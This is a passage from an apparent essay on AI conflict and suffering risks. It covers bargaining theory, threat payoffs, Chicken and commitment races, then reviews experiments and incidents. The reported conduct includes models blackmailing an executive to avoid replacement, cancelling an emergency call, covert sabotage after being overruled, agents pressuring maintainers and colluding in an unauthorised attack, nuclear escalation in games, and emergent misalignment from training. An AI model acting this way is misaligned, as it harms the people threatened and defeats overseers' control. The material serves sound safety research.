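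Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, and B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, so each gets two-thirds of the most it could use. If A follows Kalai-Smorodinsky and B follows Nash, their demands add up to about 117 units. Each regards the other's demand as extortion, and they go to war even though both adopted their rules to discourage threats.

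Kokotajlo does not treat disaster as the default, and he is not certain that commitment races are a big problem. He considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, but answers that an AI system could make a lifelong commitment by changing its own code, that its threats might be more devastating, and that reputation might restrain it less. Miller and colleagues argue that reputation would matter less because a system that broke its word could win back trust by rewriting its goals. These arguments concern what AI systems could do and include no data on how often they would do it.

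### Preferences that make fighting less costly

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides would rather settle than fight. Some agents might have conflict-seeking preferences, meaning that they would rather fight. Suppose that Alice, in the earlier example of extortion, is spiteful and values each dollar Bob loses at 5.2 cents. Pressing the button costs her $500, but wiping out his $10,000 is worth $520 to her, so her threat is credible without any commitment.

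Bob should pay the $1,000 Alice demands, because he would then have only $9,000 left to lose, and destroying it would be worth just $468 to her, too little for her to press the button. If she valued his losses at 6 cents a dollar, she would press it even after he paid, since $9,000 × 0.06 = $540. Bob would then have no reason to pay. Strong spite therefore undermines extortion, but it doesn't make the victim any safer, because Alice would press the button whether or not he paid.

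An unforgiving agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement other than the one it prefers. Two such agents with different preferred settlements behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to commit. Such agents matter particularly for outcomes worse than extinction, because these outcomes have to last, and an unforgiving agent keeps punishing even when it can no longer gain anything by it. Clifton cites an evolutionary model of bargaining in which a group of such agents can survive if more rational behaviour has disadvantages of its own.

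A preference for risk can have a similar effect. Suppose a system needs 70 of the 100 units for a project and has no use for fewer. If a war would leave the victor with 80 units, the system will prefer an even chance of winning it to any settlement that gives the system less than 70. Fearon's result assumes that leaders dislike such gambles, and he mentions Hitler as a possible exception.

Clifton thinks it quite unlikely that an agent would see no downside at all to conflict. Milder versions of these preferences are more plausible, and they still make war more likely by narrowing the range of acceptable deals. Training could produce them by rewarding systems for beating opponents instead of for doing well. A system that gives up 2 points to make its opponent lose 5 improves its lead by 3, and repeated training on such contests could teach it to value the opponent's loss.

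### When a threat pays

Agents without spite can still have good reason to commit themselves to carrying out threats. To do this, they must remove the option of backing down. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system could visibly change its goals so that breaking its word would be a large loss by its new standards. People have few ways to bind themselves in this way. Clifton notes in his 2020 research agenda that the law does not usually let people arrange to be imprisoned if they fail to carry out a threat.

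Suppose that a threatener has bound itself in this way. It demands *D*, the target gives in with probability *q*, and carrying out the threat costs *k*. (In the earlier inequality about leverage, *q* was the chance that the threatener would act.) Making the threat is worthwhile if

*qD* > (1 − *q*)*k*.

With *D* = 10, *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.2, the left side is 2 and the right side is 0.8. The threatener is therefore correct to expect a gain on average from making the threat, even though the target refuses 80 per cent of the time and each refusal ends in an executed threat.

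| Chance that the target gives in | Threatener's average gain | Is the threat worth making? | Encounters that end in an executed threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.9 | Yes | 10% |
| 50% | 4.5 | Yes | 50% |
| 20% | 1.2 | Yes | 80% |
| 10% | 0.1 | Yes | 90% |
| 5% | −0.45 | No | 0% |

The threat is no longer worth making when *q* falls below *k*/(*D* + *k*), which is 1/11 here, or about 9 per cent. Greater resistance therefore makes things worse for the hostages until targets almost always refuse, and then the threats stop. Harm is greatest when targets give in just often enough to be worth threatening.

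If carrying out the threat provokes retaliation, and the threatener loses 4 in the fight instead of 1, the threat is worth making only when the chance of payment is above about 29 per cent. It is therefore no longer worth making in the example with *q* = 0.2. A threatener that expects to make many more demands has more reason to carry out its threats, because each one it executes makes the next more convincing, which offsets some of the loss.

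Human suffering enters this calculation only by making the target more likely to pay.

The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how often advanced AI systems would give in to one another, and a real target would adjust its behaviour to the threats it faced. A rate as low as 0.2 also needs some explanation, since a target would often do better to give in if it were sure the threatener would act. The target might doubt that the threatener's commitment is real, or it might have committed itself to refusing.

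### Harm that the players do not bear

The game of Chicken can represent the case in which both sides may commit. In the table, each pair lists A's payoff and then B's, and *K* is how much each side loses in a crash. Clifton's 2020 agenda uses the same game with *K* = 10.

| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A dares** | 1, −1 | −*K*, −*K* |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Here there are two equilibria in which one player dares and the other swerves. There is also one in which both choose at random. If B dares with probability *p*, swerving is worth −*p* to A, and daring is worth (1 − *p*) − *pK*. A is willing to mix the two only if they are worth the same, which requires

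*p* = 1/*K*.

The same holds for B, so the probability that both dare at once is 1/*K*². They crash 1 per cent of the time when *K* is 10 and 0.01 per cent of the time when *K* is 100. Making the crash ten times worse therefore makes it a hundred times rarer, which supports the view that powerful AI systems would be very careful about fighting each other. But over a hundred separate encounters, the chance of at least one crash is about 63 per cent when *K* is 10 and about 1 per cent when *K* is 100.

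This restraint depends on what the players themselves stand to lose. Suppose that each AI system loses 10 in a crash, people lose 1,000, and neither system cares about people. *K* is still 10, the systems still crash 1 per cent of the time, and people lose an average of 10 per encounter. If both systems counted the human loss in full, *K* would be 1,010 and they would crash about once in a million encounters. When the systems ignore human losses, people are in the position of the citizens whose leaders do not suffer the war's losses. In its introduction to the 2022 series, the Center on Long-Term Risk also distinguishes conflict that harms humans from conflict that harms the AI systems involved.

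Chicken, like the threat inequality, is not a forecast, because its random equilibrium assumes that each player judges the other's behaviour correctly. When *K* is 10, daring is the better choice for a player who thinks the other dares less than 10 per cent of the time. If both put the figure at 5 per cent, both dare and are certain to crash.

The equilibrium is also odd because each player's rate of daring depends on the other's losses. If only B cared about people, then under the formula A would be more cautious and B would behave the same as before. More plausibly, an extortionist would see B's concern as a reason to dare, because it would expect B to swerve.

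### The case for expecting cooperation

Advanced AI seems capable of solving many of these problems. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. Even some researchers who work on preventing conflict lean this way. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but he finds several of the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident.

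Inspection could solve much of the private information problem. Clifton describes AI systems that make copies of themselves, let the copies examine one another, and have them report back only what a bargain requires. A strong B could then prove its strength without revealing how its weapons work. If agents can also make disclosure conditional on the other side's commitment to a deal, a settlement that wastes nothing is always available to them, though they still have to choose it.

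Two systems could also build a joint successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. B could not then break its promise about the data centres, because no separate B would remain. Miller and colleagues imagine one system that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. Each changes its goals to value both objects equally, and each expects to get more of what it originally wanted than it would without the alliance. If one of the partners cared about people, the merged goals could preserve some of that concern.

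Simulation is another substitute for fighting. In an example Clifton takes from Powell, two countries trust the same war simulator and let one simulated war decide who gets a territory. Each has the same chance of winning as in a real war but avoids the cost of fighting one. In Fearon's example, this would raise the value of the dispute to each side from $30 to $50.

*q* is zero for a target known never to give in, so a threatener cannot gain by threatening it. Miller and colleagues describe an AI system that publicly changes its goals so that giving in to blackmail becomes terrible by its own standards.

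### Reasons cooperation could still fail

A policy of refusing to give in to threats deters only those who learn of it before they commit to a threat. Suppose that system A expects most systems with B's background to give in, and binds itself to a threat before it has examined B. If B never gives in, A carries out the threat, even though A would have gained nothing by threatening B if it had known B's policy.

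Deciding which demands B should refuse is also hard. Miller and colleagues compare a negotiator who insists on $80 out of $100 with one who asks for $50, and with a barista who will not sell a café latte for less than $3.95. All three withhold something unless they get their price, and a system that refused every such demand could not trade. A system that refuses only unfair demands needs a definition of fairness, and Kokotajlo's two systems went to war over how to define it.

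Inspection and joint successors take time to develop. If a system has to pause its military or economic growth while it makes itself easier to inspect, a rival may overtake it. Clifton considers this most plausible in the early stages of a transition in which several AI systems are becoming powerful at once. Early systems may also be able to start a destructive conflict before they can design successors, examine an opponent's workings or foresee disputes. They might then be little better than humans at settling disputes.

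Verification may have permanent limits too. A system that hands over its code still has to prove that this is the code it runs. A very complex civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many factors that an observer could discover it only by running compute-intensive simulations of how that civilisation would respond to each possible demand.

Greater honesty and more credible promises may not help, even where they are possible. A system that cannot commit to carrying out a threat may never make one, but a system that can commit without fully convincing its target will make threats that fail. Clifton says internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk supports the worry that more credible commitments could increase total losses from conflict, though he gives no figures. According to his 2020 agenda, transparency could also help or hurt. A country that watches its rival closely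 may catch it building a doomsday device, but the rival has more reason to build one if others can see it.

Joint successors carry their own risk. As the paperclip story continues, the two allies meet a third system that likes thumbtacks and hates paperclips. It threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By the standards they now share, the extra thumbtacks make up for the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original paperclip system has accepted two deals, each an improvement by the goals it held at the time, and now opposes what it first wanted. If human welfare replaced paperclips in the story, a system that began by caring about people could become their enemy without anyone breaking an agreement. Miller and colleagues suggest that a system could refuse any later change that would be bad by its original goals, but this might make it a less trustworthy partner.

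Incompatible commitments are the hardest of these problems to remove, because even with perfect credibility and disclosure, an agent does not know what others will commit to next. Fallback rules may limit the damage. For example, two systems could agree in advance to try another round of bargaining before they fight if their demands clash. Safe Pareto improvements are a more developed proposal of this kind. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, argued that artificial superintelligence would have little trouble with the whole problem. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still held the much weaker view that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two demands from growing into a disaster.

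The optimistic case is therefore stronger for mature AI systems with time to examine one another than for the first powerful ones. Early systems might lack the means to keep millions of people alive and in misery for decades, so many early conflicts would probably end in deaths or in a settlement. But a system that commits early to punishing a rival, or builds a successor to do so, may gain the means to inflict lasting suffering after it can no longer reverse that commitment.

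## What current AI systems do when they threaten, retaliate or bargain

Today's most capable AI systems are language models, trained first to predict text and then to act as helpful assistants. Developers increasingly run them as agents that send emails, write software and deal with other agents. If the first powerful AI systems are developed from these models, they may share tendencies that experiments on current models can reveal, such as a readiness to threaten people or a reluctance to make concessions when bargaining.

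The same experiments cannot show how superhuman systems would settle a dispute over the world. Those systems might inspect one another, build joint successors or commit themselves in advance, and current models could do none of these things in the experiments. This evidence also doesn't measure the probability of an outcome worse than extinction. A model tried blackmail in 96 per cent of runs of one fictional scenario, but nobody knows how to convert that rate into a chance that people will one day live in lasting misery.

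### Blackmail and pressure on people

The best-known experiments on threats come from Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers, including Anthropic itself. Each model played "Alex", an AI system that oversees email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the emails that an executive called Kyle plans to replace it that day and is having an affair. In the main version, the instructions also told the model to serve American interests, while the company had adopted a more global outlook that the replacement model shared. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model and counted how often the model used the affair as leverage.

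| Model | Blackmail when facing replacement and a conflict of goals | Blackmail when facing replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | about 0% | about 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone. The opportunity alone therefore didn't lead the models to blackmail, and several did so only when they also had a goal to defend.

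The scenario pushed the models hard. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Anthropic had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. A model could accept its replacement, as Llama 4 Maverick did, but had no honest way to prevent it. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, along with two similar rules, cut its blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

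It is also unclear whether the models believed the scenario was real. In another 500 runs, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed Kyle in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was a test. This could mean that tests understate the danger, but a model's written reasoning does not reliably show what it believes.

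Like the chip engineers in the earlier example of coercion, Kyle controls something the AI system needs. The experiment supports one step in that example, which is that a model can find out what a person cares about and turn it into a threat without being told to. The rates cover only attempts at blackmail, so they don't show what a model would do once Kyle had refused and exposing him could no longer save it.

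In a more contrived version, Kyle was trapped in a server room with lethal temperature and oxygen levels, and the model could cancel the emergency call. DeepSeek-R1 cancelled it in 94 per cent of runs and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in none. The model stood to gain from Kyle's death but not from his suffering, which fits the expectation that most conflict would kill people rather than keep them in misery.

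Anthropic says that newer Claude models no longer blackmail Kyle and that every model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the test (heise, *Anthropic finds answer*). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces the original behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations rather than tasks in which a model uses tools. According to the paper, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from internet text, treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and acts as an AI in such a story would.

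Their experiments also show that a developer could easily improve a model's test results without changing its underlying disposition. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over three tests. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI only advised a user on an ethical dilemma, worked equally well and seemed to carry over better to other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios resembling the test, almost never blackmailed. In unfamiliar situations, however, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

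Kutasov and colleagues ran these experiments on models whose initial training ended before the blackmail study was published, to ensure that the training data did not include the scenario. Later models may have been trained on descriptions of it, which makes their perfect scores harder to interpret. The improvement is still evidence that training can change this disposition, at least in one company's models.

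The way a test presents a conflict also affects how often a model does harm. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on several versions of the same conflict between achieving a goal and avoiding harm. The model did harm more often when it had to respond by using a tool than when it could answer in free text. It did harm less often when it had to piece the situation together from a mailbox, mostly because it never got as far as making the choice. A low rate of harm in a realistic test may therefore mean that the model failed to notice an opportunity that a more capable model might notice.

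Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in more recent models from six developers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* describes four kinds, none of which is blackmail. In one scenario, a project leader overruled a model's objections to an experiment and restricted its right to post messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models never did so in a total of 200 runs, though many of them interfered openly. The team had looked for scenarios that would produce failures, particularly in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so these counts cannot be used to rank the models. They do suggest that a system in conflict with people may prefer acting secretly to making threats, and acting secretly gives it no reason to hold anyone hostage.

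Lynch and colleagues recount one of two cases that involved real people, the "MJ Rathbun incident". An autonomous agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reconsider. This is closer to an executed threat than the blackmail test was, because the agent did harm after a refusal.

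The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described the other case in August 2026. It had run one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which was running without some of its safeguards. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

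These events are evidence that AI systems also put pressure on people outside invented stories. But the agent in the UK AISI case used deception and social pressure and did not threaten harm, and the harm in the matplotlib case was to one man's reputation. Neither agent could physically hurt people, let alone keep them alive while hurting them.

### Escalation in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how language models respond to each other's threats. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

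On every turn, each side publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, and the two did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this was an accident.

Opponents reduced their level of force after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included both threats and actual strikes. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of choices.

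Under the earlier calculation of when threats are worthwhile, threatening a target that gave in 25 per cent of the time would still benefit the threatener if the target did not retaliate, and the threatener would have to carry out three-quarters of its threats. The comparison with Payne's games is only approximate, because a player in them could reduce its level of force without meeting any demand.

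Accidents caused some of the worst damage. In three cases, a side launched all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose to do so once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme action, which the program then raised to the maximum. As with the faulty meter in the earlier retaliation scenario, the opponent could not tell an accident from an attack.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games without one, it showed restraint, lost every match against another model and used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 per cent of its matches. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint, and Gemini cited that reputation shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Testing GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have made it look peaceful. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different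 scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

Payne also concludes that credibility on both sides sped up conflict instead of deterring it. If this were true of later systems, better ways of making believable commitments would increase the danger. However, the evidence is three games that followed three different patterns, which is too little to support a general rule. The game between two copies of Claude, which found each other highly credible, reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 rated each other just as credible, but their game lasted 40 turns. Two copies of Gemini distrusted each other, and their game reached nuclear use on the first turn.

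The games' design encouraged aggression but did not require it. Some scenarios included a warning that a country would lose its allies if it backed down, and every game ended with a winner. A model that treats the exercise as a game it should win has little reason to surrender, and it may have learned from fiction how leaders behave in nuclear crises. Real rivals would have something to lose and could seek a settlement that left both better off.

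Payne reports that an earlier study, by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, also found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the framing of the scenario strongly affected their choices. The tendency to escalate has therefore appeared in more than one generation of models and more than one study design, but Payne's exact rates come from a small number of games. None of these studies tested whether a model would use civilian suffering as leverage against an opponent that cared about it.

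### Bargaining between language models

An experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing that. It studied whether one agent could persuade, deceive or coerce another. In three of the settings, an agent asks an overseer, also a language model, to approve something that breaks a written policy. To make coercion possible, the researchers gave the first agent tools that could disrupt the overseer's work or expose a named human to financial and reputational harm. The overseer saw the consequences in system alerts, so the threats were credible.

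Instructing an agent to coerce raised the overseer's approval rate by about 6 percentage points, while instructing it to deceive raised the rate by about 31. Both figures may overstate the effect, because only the instructed agents could keep arguing after a refusal. Most of the models that coerced made explicit threats, including some threats to harm the named human. The overseer never gave such a threat as its reason for approving.

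That last result bears on whether threatening people gives one AI system leverage over another. Judging by their stated reasons, these overseers did not give way to protect a person, but a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its behavior. The threatened harm was also far milder than torment. Because the models were instructed to attempt coercion, the experiment measures how well they can coerce one another, not how often they would do so without instructions. Even with instructions, Smith and colleagues found coercion harder to elicit than the other methods.

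In another setting, two agents representing different people negotiated a meeting time. Coercion brought some gains, but failed negotiations largely cancelled them. Deception worked much better, so a selfish agent that knew these results would rely more on lying than it otherwise would, and less on threats.

Payne describes a 2025 tournament in which he and Alloui-Cros had AI models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and punished those who betrayed it, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when opponents took advantage of them, and Claude adapted to its opponent. Punishing betrayal can be good strategy in a repeated game, so Gemini's behaviour is not a sign of spite. But the results show that models from different developers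 can follow different rules about punishment in the same dispute, and clashes between such rules are one source of incompatible commitments.

Much of what goes wrong when language models bargain is less dramatic, because they simply miss deals that both sides would prefer:

- In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026), agents from three model families with their built-in reasoning switched on failed to reach agreement in all 135 runs. When the researchers added a ledger to the same negotiations and included a fourth family, 141 of 180 runs ended in a deal.
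- In *From Chats to Markets* (2026), which covers 160 tasks, agents agreed easily but usually on poor terms. Claude's deals left nothing to be gained by both sides in only 21.2 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.4's in 14.5 per cent. Deals that were also fair made up about 8 per cent for each.
- In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), agents that knew the other side's priorities still failed to turn the knowledge into trades that served their own. Making them write down what they would give and what they wanted did not help.

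A change in the set-up took agents from almost no deals to mostly deals, so we shouldn't treat either of the first two results as a fixed property of language models. The third result matters more for the theory. If private information were the only obstacle to a settlement, telling each side what the other wants should remove much of the problem. For these agents it didn't, which supports the concern that early AI systems might be little better than people at settling disputes. But a missed sale, unlike a fight, only leaves the two sides with less than they could have had and doesn't harm third parties.

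AI agents can also cooperate very well when they share a goal. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, divides failures among AI systems into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, where collusion means cooperation that humans do not want. The largest known incident of 2026 falls under collusion. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working separately on a computer-security test shared an unauthorised message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, about 1,200 agents were on the board and 700 joined the attack. The agents had mostly been helping one another cheat on the test.

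The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in August 2026 as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. The incident is evidence of coordination, not conflict. The agents came from one developer and had similar tasks, so they had little to fight over, and the incident doesn't show how agents with opposed goals would treat one another. If anything, it suggests that many copies of similar systems could come to act as one, in which case the number of AI agents would be a poor measure of the number of rivals.

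### Harmful traits that spread through training

A spiteful AI could do harm without demanding anything, so it matters whether training could produce spite by accident. In experiments that the Center on Long-Term Risk lists among its research, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user. On subjects unrelated to code, the models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and deceived people. In some cases, up to half of their answers were like this. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

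When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, the effect did not appear. The code was equally insecure, so the model must have been learning something from the apparent intention behind it. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* explains this by proposing that a language model has learned to play many characters, and that training adjusts which one it plays as the assistant. On this account, a model that learns to cheat at coding also learns that it is the sort of character who cheats, and takes on that character's other traits.

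The best-replicated result in this section is that models can become malicious after researchers train them on a narrow behaviour, even when the researchers don't ask for malice. It appears in models from OpenAI and Alibaba, and Anthropic saw something similar after training Claude to cheat on coding tasks. Training GPT-4.1 on more than a thousand examples of gaming harmless tasks, such as writing poems to exploit a flawed scoring rule, led it to fantasise about dictatorship and encourage users to poison their husbands. Woodruff (2025) trained the same model on unpopular tastes in music and architecture, and it gave misaligned answers 15.9 per cent of the time.

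These findings have changed what the Center on Long-Term Risk studies. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a shift from measuring dangerous traits to understanding and steering how they emerge, with more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. The center now also considers systems that would want to create suffering outside any conflict. It chose this work partly because nobody has access to the future systems it worries about, and no single path to catastrophe seems especially likely.

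Emergent misalignment makes accidental malice more plausible than it seemed a few years ago, but a model gives up nothing by producing a malicious answer. In the earlier example, the spiteful Alice gave up $500 to ruin Bob. To test whether a model has preferences like hers, a researcher would have to see whether it gives up something it otherwise pursues in order to make someone else worse off.

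## How bad the worst cases are under a single AI order

An AI system willing to give up resources to make others suffer could do so even without a rival. If it controlled the world alone, nobody could fight it or rescue its victims. We therefore have to weigh the dangers of rivalry against those of the single order that would replace it.

The argument for variance treats the single order as worth about zero, but human extinction does not guarantee this. Gloor (2016) points out in *Suffering-focused AI safety* that futures in which uncontrolled AI destroys humanity might still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. If an AI system killed everyone and then filled its data centres with minds in pain, the result would be worse than an empty world.

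### Suffering as a by-product

Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, expects that a rogue AI in control of Earth would colonise the galaxy and achieve remarkable things in science and engineering, without necessarily caring about the suffering of weaker creatures. An AI system in sole control might use digital workers for much of this labour. Sotala and Gloor call such workers "suffering subroutines" if they can suffer.

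Their argument starts from biology, where pain evolved because it guides behaviour. This suggests that pain might be the simplest way to make an agent avoid damage. A superintelligence that wanted reliable workers might copy the method and leave out joy. On one psychological theory, negative emotions trigger specific responses, such as flight from danger, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build an individual's skills and resources. A ruler that wanted to stay in control would have little use for independent workers, so it might create a population that feels pain and almost nothing else.

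Sotala and Gloor score such a population by counting a mostly happy life as +1, no life as 0 and a mostly unhappy life as −1. By this measure, if unhappy lives outnumber happy ones across all generations, the future is worse than if nobody had existed. A world staffed by workers who feel only pain would lack the good lives that might outweigh a great many bad ones in a flourishing civilisation. The paper cites an estimate that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds. If one in a billion of them suffered and the rest felt nothing, 10¹⁶ minds would suffer, over a million times the number of people alive today.

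Simulations could also cause suffering. A superintelligence might simulate human minds to study psychology, or the evolution of life to learn how often intelligence appears. If the simulated beings were detailed enough to be conscious, the experiments could hurt them. DiGiovanni adds that a civilisation might simulate alien societies to avoid harmful encounters with them, and might leave the suffering in to keep the results accurate or to save effort.

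There are several reasons to doubt that incidental suffering would be common:

- It may be easy to design minds that work well without suffering. DiGiovanni thinks that this source would then be unlikely by default.
- Efficiency can end cruelty as well as cause it. Sotala and Gloor cite West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Machines reduced the demand for slaves, and meat grown from cells could do the same for factory farming.
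- A simulation run for research can stop once it has answered the question.
- Nobody knows which programs, if any, can suffer. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, a data centre full of simple workers might contain none.

The argument from efficiency is less reassuring when the ruler is an indifferent AI. Some people will pay more for meat from animals that lived well, but an indifferent system would not make even a trivial sacrifice to spare its workers suffering.

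Most of this suffering would fall on digital minds. Humans would survive in misery under a single order only if the system had some reason to keep them alive.

### Goals that are almost right

An AI system whose goal refers to people can have a reason to keep them alive in terrible conditions. Suppose designers want a system to keep people alive and well, but it learns only to keep them alive. It confines people where nothing can injure them, prevents suicide and ignores any pain that isn't a sign of fatal illness. It continues this for as long as it can, whereas a system with the goal of making paperclips would probably have killed them.

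This is a near miss because the designers almost got the goal right. DiGiovanni describes another version, in which a system cares about sentient minds but misunderstands happiness and fills the world with minds that suffer. A reversed goal is the most extreme version because the system uses an accurate picture of what people value to produce the opposite.

OpenAI's accidentally reversed language model shows that this outcome takes more than a reversed reward. The bug flipped the signs of both the reward and a penalty that kept the text natural. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, not fluent text. OpenAI could stop the training run, but a system in control of the world could prevent anyone from stopping it.

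The risk of a near miss need not fall steadily as alignment improves. A near miss is very unlikely if nobody tries to give an AI system human values, and impossible if the attempt succeeds perfectly. The risk is highest somewhere in between, and nobody knows whether present methods are approaching that point or have passed it. DiGiovanni gives this as one reason better alignment might not reliably reduce s-risks, although he also thinks an unaligned system might be especially willing to start conflicts that lead to suffering.

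Developers train AI systems on human writing and human judgements, so even a misaligned system might end up with goals that involve humans. Some writers argue that human misery would be an extraordinary coincidence because only a tiny fraction of all possible goals involve people, but developers don't pick goals at random. A value of zero is therefore easier to defend for a single order whose AI has nothing human in its goals than for one whose designers nearly succeeded.

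### Cruelty without opposition

Researchers have found that sadism, psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation tend to occur together in people. DiGiovanni infers that those who want others to suffer may be unusually good at gaining power. A human tyrant with an obedient AI would not count as a single AI order, because a human is in control. But an AI system might acquire a similar combination of traits from human data, and experiments on emergent misalignment make this somewhat more plausible.

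Rival AI systems may take revenge to deter the next attack, but a system that has defeated all its rivals has little need for deterrence. It would keep punishing only if it valued punishment for its own sake, was bound by an earlier commitment, or wanted to show its subjects its power, as human dictators sometimes do.

Human tyrants also die, and their successors may be milder. An AI system would have strong reasons to ensure that its successors kept its goals, because a successor with different goals would do less to advance them. DiGiovanni suggests that the first system able to defeat its competitors and lock in its goals could begin a "persistent state", which the world would not leave for a very long time.

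A permanent order would last whether it was tolerable or terrible. A sole ruler could prevent almost any outcome it wanted to, including cruelty by others, so Sotala and Gloor present superintelligence as a possible cure for astronomical suffering as well as a cause. They hope for a system with suitable values. A misaligned ruler might still suppress cruelty as a waste of resources, but its subjects could not rely on that.

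### One dominant actor or several

Many of the dangers above concern the goals one system might have, but conflict depends on how many systems there are. To Clifton, one dominant actor seems preferable at first sight because it makes conflict less likely, though he adds two qualifications.

His first point is that the benefit comes only after one actor dominates. Until then, the prospect of a permanent winner could make the struggle more dangerous, and the transition to a unified world might be the most dangerous period. A system that expects a rival to take control next year may have nothing to lose by attacking or making threats now, much like a declining power that starts a preventive war.

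How long that period lasts depends partly on the pace of progress. Clifton asks whether to expect sudden jumps in AI capabilities, which might make a single winner more likely. A system that pulled far ahead within days might take control before anyone could resist, whereas gradual progress would give several contenders time to arm. He also asks whether anyone could promote a more concentrated distribution of power without contributing to an arms race. Such a race might cause the conflict that a single order was meant to prevent.

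The other qualification comes from research on international relations. Clifton cites work by Deutsch and Singer, by Waltz, and by Christensen and Snyder as a sign that there is no simple answer to which distributions of power are safest. Much of this debate is about whether a world with two great powers is safer than one with several, so it is more relevant to how many rivals would be safest than to whether to have any. Unlike states, AI systems might also be able to copy themselves, merge or inspect one another.

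Rivalry may not last either. In the example that Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give of their model, a single system is left with a probability of 0.92 or more. Suppose that a single order has a 3 per cent chance of being worse than extinction, whichever system ends up in charge. A world that begins with rivals then has a

0.92 × 3 ≈ 2.8 per cent

chance of ending up in such an order, and conflict along the way can only add to the danger. On these numbers, choosing rivals hardly avoids the worst cases of a single order.

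The calculation assumes that the survivor of a long war is as likely to be cruel as a system that took power quickly. The survivor may be more likely to be cruel if war favours the ruthless, or less likely if it needed allies and kept them by honouring its agreements. If a single order could come about only through a war between contenders, the harm from that war would also count against the single order.

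### Comparing each source of suffering

| Source | Under a single AI order | Among rival AI systems | Which looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
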